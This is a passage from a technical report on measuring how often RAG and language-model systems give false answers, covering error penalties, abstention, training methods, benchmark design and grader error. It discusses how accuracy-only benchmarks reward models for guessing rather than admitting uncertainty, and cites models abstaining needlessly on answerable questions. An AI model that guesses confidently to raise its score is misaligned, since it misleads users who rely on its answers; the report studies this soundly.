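Accuracy sets an upper limit on the misinformation rate, which is enough for some purposes. An employer who can tolerate false answers to 2% of questions can approve a system that is 98% accurate without measuring anything else. But an employer whose limit is 0.5% would need an accuracy of at least 99.5% to be sure of meeting it. Judging by accuracy alone, this employer would have to reject a system that answers 95% of questions correctly, answers 0.1% wrongly and declines the rest, even though its misinformation rate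 is well within the limit.

As accuracy rises, the range of possible misinformation rates narrows, but one system can still give false answers many times as often as another that is equally accurate. If a service with 98% accuracy handles a million questions a month, it fails to answer 20,000 correctly. These could be 20,000 false answers, or 200 false answers and 19,800 refusals.

The three commercial products that do Rosario and colleagues tested in 2026 show a smaller difference of this kind. The product built on Google's Gemini had the highest accuracy of the three, at 96.8%, but also the highest misinformation rate, at about 3.0%. OpenAI's product was right on 94.8% of questions and wrong on about 1.9%. Per million questions, the Gemini product would give 20,000 more right answers than OpenAI's, but also about 11,000 more false ones.

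The ceiling also applies only if accuracy and misinformation are measured in the same unit, such as claims or whole answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) tested eight RAG systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. One system, which used GPT-5, averaged 18 claims per answer on data protection. Only 1.5% of those claims were unsupported or contradicted, but 20% of the answers contained at least one such claim. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure as 98.5% accuracy, but a reader who applied the ceiling to whole answers would wrongly conclude that at most 1.5% of them contained such a claim.

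A system with an overall accuracy of 98% can still be wrong often on one group of questions. If overall accuracy is a and the group makes up a share s of all questions, the group's misinformation rate can be as high as (1 − a)/s, up to a maximum of 100%. For example, if 5% of staff questions concern employees who work in two countries, a system with 98% overall accuracy could give false answers to 40% of those questions. An overall misinformation rate would not reveal this either, so evaluators need to report wrong answers and abstentions separately for each important group. If the system abstains on that 40% instead of answering falsely, its accuracy is the same, but the employees know to ask someone else.

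Error rates can vary widely between groups of questions. *FATHOMS-RAG* (Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested systems on 93 questions about scientific papers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave wrong or incomplete answers, without abstaining, to 21% of all questions. The rate was 6% for questions that needed only text from one paper and 50% for those that combined text, tables or images from several papers. The last group was very small, apparently ten questions, so the 50% is only a rough estimate. However, the other models showed similar differences between the same two groups, from 6% to 40% for GPT-4.1 and from 10% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

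**Questions with no answer in the corpus.** If evaluators write their questions from the documents, every question has an answer to find. Real users don't know what the corpus contains. If a share g of their questions has no answer there, the misinformation rate in use is

m = (1 − g) × m₁ + g × m₀,

where m₁ is the rate on questions that the corpus can answer and m₀ is the rate on those it cannot. High accuracy on a test of answerable questions puts a ceiling on m₁ but none on m₀.

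On the 18 unanswerable questions in the test by do Rosario and colleagues, the Gemini product gave 20 wrong answers in 54 trials. OpenAI's product gave 6 wrong answers and declined to answer 42 times. On the other 982 questions, the published counts imply accuracies of about 97% for the Gemini product and 96% for OpenAI's, so a test without the unanswerable questions would have shown little difference between them.

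The gap would grow if more questions had no answer in the corpus. If the share of such questions were 10% instead of 1.8%, and each product behaved as it did in the test, the misinformation rates would be about 5.8% for the Gemini product and 2.7% for OpenAI's. If every answer to an unanswerable question had been false, as might happen with a private staff handbook, the rates would be about 12% and 4%. The test included no private documents, but Do Rosario and colleagues expect them to have this kind of effect.

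## How should a wrong answer be weighed against no answer?

To choose between a system that answers more questions and one that makes fewer errors, an evaluator has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The evaluator can express this as an error penalty, L. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Reporting accuracy alone amounts to setting L at 0, which treats a wrong answer as no worse than an abstention.

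### When answering scores better than abstaining

If p is the probability that the system's answer is right, the expected score for giving it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering is better when this expression is above 0, which rearranges to

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The table gives the confidence threshold t for four penalties, along with the total score of the handbook system that answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 100 wrongly.

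| Error penalty (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Score of the handbook system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 600 |
| 1 | 50% | 500 |
| 3 | 75% | 300 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 |

The system gives six right answers for each wrong one, so its score reaches zero at L = 6. At L = 9 the score is negative, and the employer would do better with a system that never answered.

An employer can estimate L by comparing a right answer and a wrong answer with no answer. Suppose an employee who gets no answer spends ten minutes finding the page in the handbook, so a right answer saves ten minutes. If a wrong answer about the dress code wastes half an hour, L is 3. If an employee returns to work a month early because of a wrong answer about parental leave, they lose about 160 working hours of leave, so L is 960 and the system should answer only when its answer is at least about 99.9% likely to be right.

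Some scoring schemes give credit for abstentions instead of deducting points for errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, that the two approaches are equivalent. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. They prefer giving credit for abstentions because it is easier to understand. With 75% credit for abstaining, it makes sense to answer only when more than 75% sure.

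### The curve of errors against questions answered

The idea of penalising errors to control abstention predates language models by decades. Kalai and colleagues credit it to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which is about pattern-recognition machines that can reject an input instead of risking a mistake.

Suppose the handbook system can estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right. Of 1,000 questions, it has a 98% chance of being right on 500, 80% on 200, 60% on another 200 and 30% on the last 100. It answers the questions with the highest estimated chance first.

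| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Wrong share of answers | Highest score when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 10 | 2.0% | L = 9 |
| 700 | 650 | 50 | 7.1% | L = 3 |
| 900 | 770 | 130 | 14.4% | L = 1 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20.0% | L = 0 |

The curve of wrong answers plotted against questions answered gets steeper because each further group of answers is less reliable. Its slope is the chance that the next answer is wrong, and the system should stop answering where the slope rises above 1 − t. For L = 3, that limit is 25%, so the system should include the group with a 20% chance of error and leave out the group with a 40% chance.

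Changing the confidence threshold moves a system along its curve, but lowering the whole curve requires better answers or confidence scores that better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the system's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, abstaining would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion, and 20% of its answers would be wrong no matter how few it gave.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by letting a model abstain and then making it give its best guess. The researchers asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, questions about mostly obscure facts, without retrieval. When they told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it withheld 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 53% of those that would have been right. When they kept only the answers it was most confident in, by its own rating, they withheld 66%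 of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. The instruction produced fewer errors, but mainly because the model answered far fewer questions.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

With L = 0 the threshold is 0, so any chance of being right justifies an answer. Kalai and colleagues prove this for every test that gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a question has a finite number of plausible answers and one of them is correct, at least one must have some chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none. A system that has no information about the handbook therefore has a better expected score if it guesses "12 weeks" than if it abstains.

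An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), makes the same argument with two imaginary models. Model A indicates when it is uncertain and never outputs a falsehood. Model B is otherwise similar but guesses whenever it is uncertain. Some of B's guesses will be right, so B scores higher on accuracy.

The researchers worry about developers using such scores to choose training data, methods and models. A technique that turns wrong answers into abstentions leaves accuracy unchanged, and if it also loses a few right answers, accuracy falls and the technique appears to make the model worse. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI, so they have seen such choices made at a developer, although the paper doesn't measure how much leaderboards influence those choices.

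They also surveyed ten benchmarks that appeared on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an abstention might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Another of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, reports both accuracy and calibration error, which is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain that calibration error can't replace a count of wrong answers, because a model that is always wrong and gives every answer 0% confidence has no calibration error.

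None of the ten benchmarks tests retrieval. CRAG, a retrieval benchmark, already avoids the problem the survey describes because its score subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

### What a consistency check did to four models

Kalai and colleagues tested their argument on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, using four models released in 2025 without retrieval. They first recorded each model's ordinary answers. Then they added a check in which the model answered twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained if they didn't.

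The paper gives each model's accuracy and its score at L = 1. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the misinformation rate. The last column shows the penalty above which the check improves the score. This penalty equals the accuracy lost divided by the reduction in wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy without and with the check | Misinformation rate without and with the check | Check pays if L exceeds |
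|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.3 |

With the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave ten fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. But it is worth using on all of them if a wrong answer does at least 60% as much harm as a right answer does good.

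The check would probably help less with some RAG errors. It catches answers that vary between attempts, but a system that retrieves "16 weeks" from an outdated handbook is likely to give that answer both times.

### Telling the model the penalty

Evaluators have usually applied penalties only when scoring, without including the rule in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which do include it. If the penalty L is 1, the prompt would state that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. If L is 0, the prompt would instruct the model to make its best guess.

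Stating the scoring rule in the prompt can reverse the ranking of two models, even when only accuracy counts. On SimpleQA with no stated rule, GPT-5 mini was right on 16.0% of questions and an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, on 20.6%. But GPT-5 mini declined to answer 63% of the questions and o4-mini only 3%, and their misinformation rates were 21% and 77%. When the prompt specified that only right answers would count, GPT-5 mini answered nearly everything and led 21.8% to 20.2%, which shows that o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing more often.

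The researchers repeated the consistency experiment with open rubrics at L = 0, 1, 3 and 9. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty, including L = 0, where Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 71% to 73%. But the procedure was different at L = 0, where the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained, so that result is weaker support for the check than it seems.

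Open rubrics also changed the models' behavior without the check. Grok 4's average score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it knew the penalty. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still abstained far too rarely. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by refusing every question.

Two other studies found that models hardly responded to a stated penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models school mathematics, medical and graduate science questions with penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 for ten models and found much the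 same result. Telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made no real difference.

Wang and colleagues then asked each model for its confidence and discarded any answer whose confidence was below the threshold t, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the scores of all ten models, which suggests that their stated confidence contained information they had not used in their own decisions. But all ten scores were still negative, because the models were badly overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence was off by about 50 percentage points on average.

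The wording of the rule may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that it would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong answer and earn 0.4 for abstaining. Multiplying the penalty by 100 left the share of its answers that were wrong at about 42%, whereas multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 cut it to 28.5%. Kalai and colleagues described their rule as a reward for abstaining, which might be why their models responded to it, although they report similar results from a small trial with penalties. The tests also differed, since SimpleQA asks for isolated facts and several of the others require reasoning.

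Even rewarding abstention did not lead GPT-5 mini to make sensible decisions. Abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, so the model should never have answered, but the published figures imply that it answered about 43% of the questions.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use. Such a test could also show whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. Inventing a meaning for an acronym does little harm, for example, but overstating a lift's capacity could be dangerous. They also note that their three categories leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

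The first of these caveats matters less for a RAG system, because its operator can write the penalty into the system's standing instructions. Most models respond weakly to it, though, so the operator would be wise to add a separate check that withholds doubtful answers.

### How the penalty changes a ranking

Suppose one system has accuracy a₁ and misinformation rate m₁, and a more cautious one has lower rates a₂ and m₂. Their scores are a₁ − Lm₁ and a₂ − Lm₂, and these are equal when

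L = (a₁ − a₂)/(m₁ − m₂).

Suppose a right answer earns one point, no answer earns zero, and a wrong answer loses a fixed penalty. Two systems then tie when the penalty equals the difference in their rates of right answers divided by the difference in their rates of wrong answers. Above that penalty, the more cautious system scores higher. KERAG gets 73.2% of questions right and 20.2% wrong, while GPT-4o with tools gets 36.2% right and 4.7% wrong, so they tie at a penalty of 37.0/15.5, or about 2.4 points. At that penalty, answering a question raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above about 70%.

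| Error penalty (L) | KERAG, points per 100 questions | GPT-4o with tools, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.2 | 36.2 |
| 1 | 53.0 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 22.1 |
| 9 | −108.6 | −6.1 |

KERAG is clearly the better choice for film trivia. GPT-4o with tools is the best option only when the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is between about 2.4 and 7.7. Above that range, a system that always abstains does better than either. For questions about medicine doses, where L would be far above 9, neither system should answer without a further check.

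The published figures give only one point on each system's curve. If KERAG can detect which of its answers are doubtful, its developers could make it abstain more often, and it might then win at L = 3 as well. Comparing whole curves would show whether it does.

CRAG's automatic truthfulness score, like the index in AA-Omniscience, sets the penalty L at 1. Even with this modest penalty, giving GPT-4 Turbo 50 web pages and the databases lowered its score from 20.0 to 13.5. The same retrieval would have raised the score only if the penalty were below about 0.6.

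### Training models with a penalty for wrong answers

Developers can also build the penalty into training instead of stating it in a prompt. TruthRL, a method from Wei and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model generates a group of replies to each training question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

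Giving abstentions a reward of zero matters when none of the replies in a group is right. If wrong answers and abstentions both earned −1, every reply would equal the group average and the model would learn nothing from the group. With separate rewards, abstentions score above average and become more common. In groups that contained a right answer, abstentions became rarer as training went on, so the model did not learn to refuse everything.

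TruthRL trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG questions. Training raised the model's accuracy with retrieval from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut its misinformation rate from 43.5% to 19.4%. The version trained to treat abstentions as errors was more accurate, but it scores higher only if L is below about 0.2. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL's model abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on 15.5%, while some of the other versions were wrong on nearly all.

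Averaged over four question sets with retrieval, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.4% for Llama but fell slightly for Qwen2.5-7B, from 38.6% to 37.6%. The misinformation rate fell sharply for both, to 18.8% for Llama and 14.6% for Qwen.

Wei and colleagues also trained versions of Llama that lost or gained half a point for abstaining. The last column gives the score at L = 3, calculated from their published results.

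| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy | Misinformation rate | Abstentions | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a neutral reward of 0 gives the best balance and that a positive one encourages excessive abstention. This is true of their score, which sets L at 1, but for any L above about 1.7, the version they consider too cautious is the best of the three. Its training rewards correspond to a threshold of 75%, the same as L = 3, so we would expect it to do best when the evaluation uses that penalty.

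*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, designed specifically for RAG. It sorts training questions into four groups, according to whether the model can answer correctly without documents and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. Training favors "I don't know" only when both sources fail. In that group it discourages even the right answer, since the model could have reached it only by luck. In the other three groups it favors the right answer over an abstention. ERA also estimates how strongly the passages conflict with the model's own knowledge, and gives more weight in training to clear conflicts in which the retrieved evidence looks reliable.

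The paper reports precision, recall and combinations of the two, not a misinformation rate, but the rates of wrong and right answers can be estimated from those figures. On three sets of questions, ERA's version of Llama 3.1 8B answered about 18% of questions wrongly and about 38% correctly. For an earlier method that also teaches models when to abstain, the estimates are 29% and 35%. With Qwen3-8B, ERA reduced wrong answers from about 45% to 39% and raised right answers from about 31% to 45%. ERA therefore scores higher than the earlier method however heavily wrong answers are penalized.

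It is less clear whether the sorting step is worth the extra work. Wei and colleagues tried something similar, rewarding abstention on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered their truthfulness score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels going out of date as the model learned. ERA's labels are also fixed before training, but they depend on the retrieved passages. The two papers used different questions and mostly different models, so their results do not show which method is better.

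### One score or separate figures

A single score gives developers something to aim for. If a report leads with accuracy and puts the misinformation rate in an appendix, a developer trying to top a leaderboard has reason to ignore the appendix. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues argue that adding hallucination tests won't be enough and that the main benchmarks should stop rewarding guesses. Their 2025 preprint cites Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that hallucination benchmarks had not been widely adopted. A score that subtracts points for wrong answers would at least show the consistency check as an improvement, which it is for most purposes.

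A score with a fixed penalty builds in a judgement about harm that won't suit every user. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of a small model on logic puzzles with penalties from 0 to 20 and scored each version at every penalty. The version trained with no penalty had the highest average score when wrong answers weren't penalised, 0.84, but fell to −2.36 when the penalty was 20. The version trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 when the penalty was 20. No version was best at every penalty, so a leaderboard with one fixed penalty would have favoured a model that was unsuitable for many users. The team also trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. It responded in the right direction, but only weakly, and did not match the specialised versions.

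The right penalty can vary even within one system. The employer in the handbook example would accept some mistakes about the dress code but hardly any about parental leave. A single score, such as the index in AA-Omniscience, also doesn't show how many answers were right and how many were wrong.

Publishing accuracy and the misinformation rate side by side avoids most of these problems. Readers can then calculate the score for their own L. Benchmark developers who need a headline number can still combine the two figures, provided they state the penalty and show whether the ranking changes at, say, L = 3 and L = 9. An organisation with a firm limit on false answers can skip the weighting and choose the most accurate system that stays under the limit.

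## How can the rate be measured reliably?

If a system's true misinformation rate is 2%, a test of 1,000 questions will produce only about 20 wrong answers, and small faults in the test can outnumber them. For example, 30 mistaken reference answers could cause 30 correct replies to be marked wrong, raising the measured rate to 5%.

### Choosing the questions

The best questions are those users have asked, drawn at random from the system's logs. People who write questions from the documents already know the documents' content and wording. They may also write near-duplicates. SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues used to test their consistency check, includes 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed such near-duplicates and allowed only one question per source document. After further checks, 1,000 of the 4,326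 questions remained.

Removing repeated questions makes sense for a benchmark that should cover many different facts, but a test of a system in use should include them as often as users ask them. If one staff question in twenty is about the length of parental leave, a wrong answer to it misleads 5% of the people who ask, so it should count for 5% of the test.

Haas and colleagues also made their question set harder on purpose. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong, and at the end they discarded questions that the leading models all got right. That last step alone lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.4 to 55.6. Hard questions help tell strong models apart, but the error rate on them will usually be higher than the rate ordinary users experience.

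### Freezing the corpus and checking the reference answers

The evaluator then saves a dated copy of the corpus and records the model version and search settings. Otherwise, a change in the rate between March and June might come from an edited handbook rather than the system. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same questions with different sources of documents. Replacing a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with live web search raised the models' average accuracy on answerable questions by one point, to 72.3%. It also lowered their abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 46.5%. An evaluator tracking one system over time could mistake a shift of that size for a change in the model.

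Someone who knows the subject should write each reference answer from the facts as they stood on the date of the copy, and a second person should check it independently. Faulty reference answers usually inflate the misinformation rate, because a correct reply that disagrees with them counts as wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) repaired flawed items in Humanity's Last Exam. The accuracy of six leading models on the repaired items rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, so flaws in the test had caused many of the errors previously counted against them.

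Language models can draft reference answers, but experts still have to check them. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of 400 questions about hospital records, a model wrote the first version of the answers and no physician reviewed them. The developers later corrected 54 of the worst mistakes and used that version for their reported results. They planned a fully physician-checked version but had not yet produced it.

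Graders need an explicit tolerance for numerical answers. One SimpleQA question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range of 8,199 to 8,365, which changed the grade for a reply of 8,333 from incorrect to correct. They still required an exact match for small counts, which is the right rule for an answer given in weeks of parental leave.

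### Adding questions that the corpus cannot answer

Real users ask some questions that the corpus can't answer, so the test needs them too. Xie and colleagues report results for the two kinds of question separately and call this "dual accuracy". Answer accuracy is the share of answerable questions that a model gets right, and abstention accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. (They count correcting a false premise as abstaining.)

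Half of their 1,188 questions are unanswerable because they concern something unknown, contain a false assumption or leave out a necessary detail. The researchers matched these with answerable questions of similar length and meaning. For example, they paired a question about how many eggs tigers lay with one about how many cubs a tiger has. This makes it harder for a model to do well just by recognising the style of a trick question.

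Across nine models, access to search raised average answer accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered average abstention accuracy from 54.7% to 47.7%. A single accuracy figure for all the questions would have risen from about 55% to 58%, hiding the drop in abstention accuracy.

Dual accuracy doesn't give a misinformation rate, because it counts both wrong answers and needless abstentions as failures on answerable questions. The evaluator also has to measure the rate of wrong answers in each group and weight the two rates by each group's share of real questions. Suppose a system answers 2% of answerable questions wrongly and 30% of unanswerable ones. If 10% of real questions have no answer in the corpus, users get wrong answers to 4.8% of their questions, but a test with equal numbers of each kind would give 16%. To estimate the share of real questions that are unanswerable, someone has to check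 a sample of logged questions against the corpus.

An evaluator can easily make an unanswerable question by removing the evidence for an answerable one. For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese, each with at least eight passages, some containing the evidence and others only looking relevant. They then deleted the passages with the evidence to produce 54 unanswerable versions with identical wording. They also edited passages to create six cases with contradictory or cut-off evidence, for a total of 114 questions, and translated the set into English. An evaluator who removes evidence from a whole corpus must also look for other copies of the answer, such as an old memo that repeats a deleted handbook passage.

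Removing the evidence works only if the model doesn't already know the answer. If an evaluator deletes a page about US federal family leave, a model can still correctly reply "12 weeks" from its training. Itai and colleagues prevented this by inventing the companies, products and people in their questions. Two of the three question writers independently reviewed every item and kept it only if the passages were enough to derive the answer, a model could not answer from training alone, and the invented facts did not contradict real ones. A correct answer therefore strongly suggests that the model used the passages.

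Models can still draw on general knowledge when the names are invented. When a passage broke off and the question was ambiguous, they often filled the gap with something plausible. Tests with invented documents also can't detect an outdated page in the employer's handbook, so they work best alongside real questions.

These results are another reason to report separate figures for the two groups. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, had the highest abstention score of the 15 models, about 96% averaged over the two languages, but it abstained on 26% of the questions it had enough evidence to answer. GPT-4.1 mini scored 83% on abstention and declined 3% of the answerable questions. Each language has only 54 answerable questions, so one reply changes a score by almost two points, and small differences between models mean little.

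### Running the system and grading its replies

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the evaluator should run the whole question set more than once. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test of factual recall, reports averages over three runs. Extra runs show how much a system's answers vary, but they can't replace extra questions, because three runs of 300 questions still cover only 300 questions.

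The simplest automatic grader, exact match, accepts a reply only if it matches the text of a reference answer, apart from details such as capital letters. It would reject "You are entitled to sixteen weeks" when the reference is "16 weeks". A model grader compares meanings instead. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared several graders with people who looked up the facts. The table shows four of the graders, tested on 384 answers from five question-answering systems. The last column applies their error rates to an imaginary system that answers 2% of questions wrongly and the rest correctly.

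| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Rate it would report for a true 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% | 82% |
| Reference answer appears somewhere in the reply | 5.8% | 28.4% | 30% |
| Model grader with reference answers | 2.7% | 19.8% | 21% |
| Model grader with reference answers and retrieved facts | 7.3% | 8.2% | 10% |

The last grader is the researchers' own. If a reply matches a reference answer, the grader accepts it. Otherwise, it checks the reply against a note that a model compiled from Wikipedia. It can give partial credit, so its percentages are average scores.

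Exact match is useless for measuring misinformation in full-sentence replies. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found that exact match and word overlap agreed with human judgements less closely than any of three model graders did.

Much of the model grader's 21% in the third row comes from poor reference answers. The questions come from older public datasets whose answer lists are often incomplete or out of date. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers the original labels marked incorrect were factually correct, and that 4% of those marked correct were wrong. In their development data, a similar grader wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. A grader with carefully checked references should do considerably better.

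Model graders in other studies also rejected too many right answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model grader with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The grader and the raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers. Another 10.8% were correct answers that the grader marked incorrect, often because they lacked detail, and 0.9% were incorrect answers that it marked correct. As a result, the grader marked 37.9% of the answers incorrect, compared with 28.0% for the human raters.

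The direction of the bias can change with the grader and the task. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 judgements by each of three models on school mathematics. Gemma 2 27B was too lenient, with a 15% rate of accepting wrong answers, while GPT-4o accepted none but had a 10% rate of rejecting right ones. Every mistake involved units. LIT-RAGBench's rules can also fail a correct answer over its units. If the question asks for gigabytes and the reference answer is 0.5 GB, they fail a reply of "500 MB", which may be unhelpful but isn't misinformation.

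Adding a third label makes agreement harder. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) had a person label 330 RAG answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Its best model grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the person's label 68.7% of the time. Newer graders are probably better, but this is a reason to validate a grader on the labels it will use.

Graders also confuse wrong answers with abstentions. Xie and colleagues had a person check GPT-4o mini's grades for 100 replies to unanswerable questions. The person disagreed with 16 of the grades, and in 10 of those cases GPT-4o mini had labelled the reply an abstention while the person labelled it an answer. The researchers call this bias conservative and consider it acceptable because it doesn't favour any one model. However, it makes the measured misinformation rate too low, because some answers that should count as wrong are counted as abstentions.

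Some of this confusion comes from the grading instructions. Haas and colleagues graded each reply ten times and read those whose grades varied most. These included soft refusals and claims that the information does not exist. Their revised instructions count a reply as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one, whereas the instructions that Xie and colleagues use count a nearly identical list of guesses as incorrect. The two rules would give different misinformation rates for the same replies, so an evaluator should publish the grading instructions along with the rate.

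A grader may also reply that it can't judge an answer. Feng and colleagues found that 79% to 89% of such answers were correct. Leaving these answers out of the total can raise or lower the misinformation rate, depending on whether errors are less or more common among them than among the rest, so a person should grade them.

Human graders are the standard for all these comparisons, but they make mistakes too. Feng and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 44 of 400 answers, and a third settled the disputes. Faithfulness can be even harder to judge. In Bao, Li and colleagues' *FaithBench* (2024), annotators, most of them experts, marked unsupported statements in summaries that automatic detectors had disagreed about. In some batches, their first-round agreement was no better than chance, though it improved greatly after they discussed their labels. If the true rate is 2%, disagreement on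 even a few per cent of replies matters, so at least two people should grade each reply independently and resolve their differences.

### Why grader mistakes dominate at low rates

Suppose a system gives 20 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, a true rate of 2%. A model grader catches 90% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 3% of the other replies.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers and abstentions | Total |
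|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as wrong | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 951 | 953 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The grader labels about 97% of replies correctly, but it gives a rate of about 4.7%, more than twice the true one. Of its 47 flags, 29 are false, because correct replies outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1 and mislabeling even a small share of them produces many false flags.

The same grader would be nearly accurate on a much worse system. At a true rate of 30%, it would miss misinformation in 3% of all replies and falsely flag another 2.1%, for a reported rate of 29.1%. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 23%, and the grader overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. A grader that has worked well on a difficult benchmark can therefore badly overstate the rate for a good product.

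Grader error also makes good systems look more alike. If two systems have true rates of 1% and 2%, their measured rates would be 3.9% and 4.7%. The better system gives half as many wrong answers, but a buyer would see only a modest improvement. Even a system that made no errors would have a measured rate of 3%.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the evaluator knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, a formula can remove their average effect:

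M = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

- M is the corrected misinformation rate.
- p is the share of all replies that the grader flags as wrong.
- Se, the sensitivity, is the share of truly wrong answers that it flags.
- Sp, the specificity, is the share of all other replies, including abstentions, that it correctly leaves unflagged.

True flags make up M × Se of all replies, and false flags make up (1 − M) × (1 − Sp). Setting their sum equal to p and solving for M gives the correction formula. In the example, p is 0.0474, Se is 0.90 and Sp is 0.97, so M = 0.0174/0.87 = 2%.

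Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model graders. Both papers use it to estimate accuracy, so a "positive" reply is a correct one in those papers but a wrong one in this report.

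To estimate Se and Sp, people grade a calibration set, which is a sample of replies that the model has also graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, did this for GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of review items were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these figures to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs.

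A calibration set of that size would be far too small for a low misinformation rate. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate, which in the notation here is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − M)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + M² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

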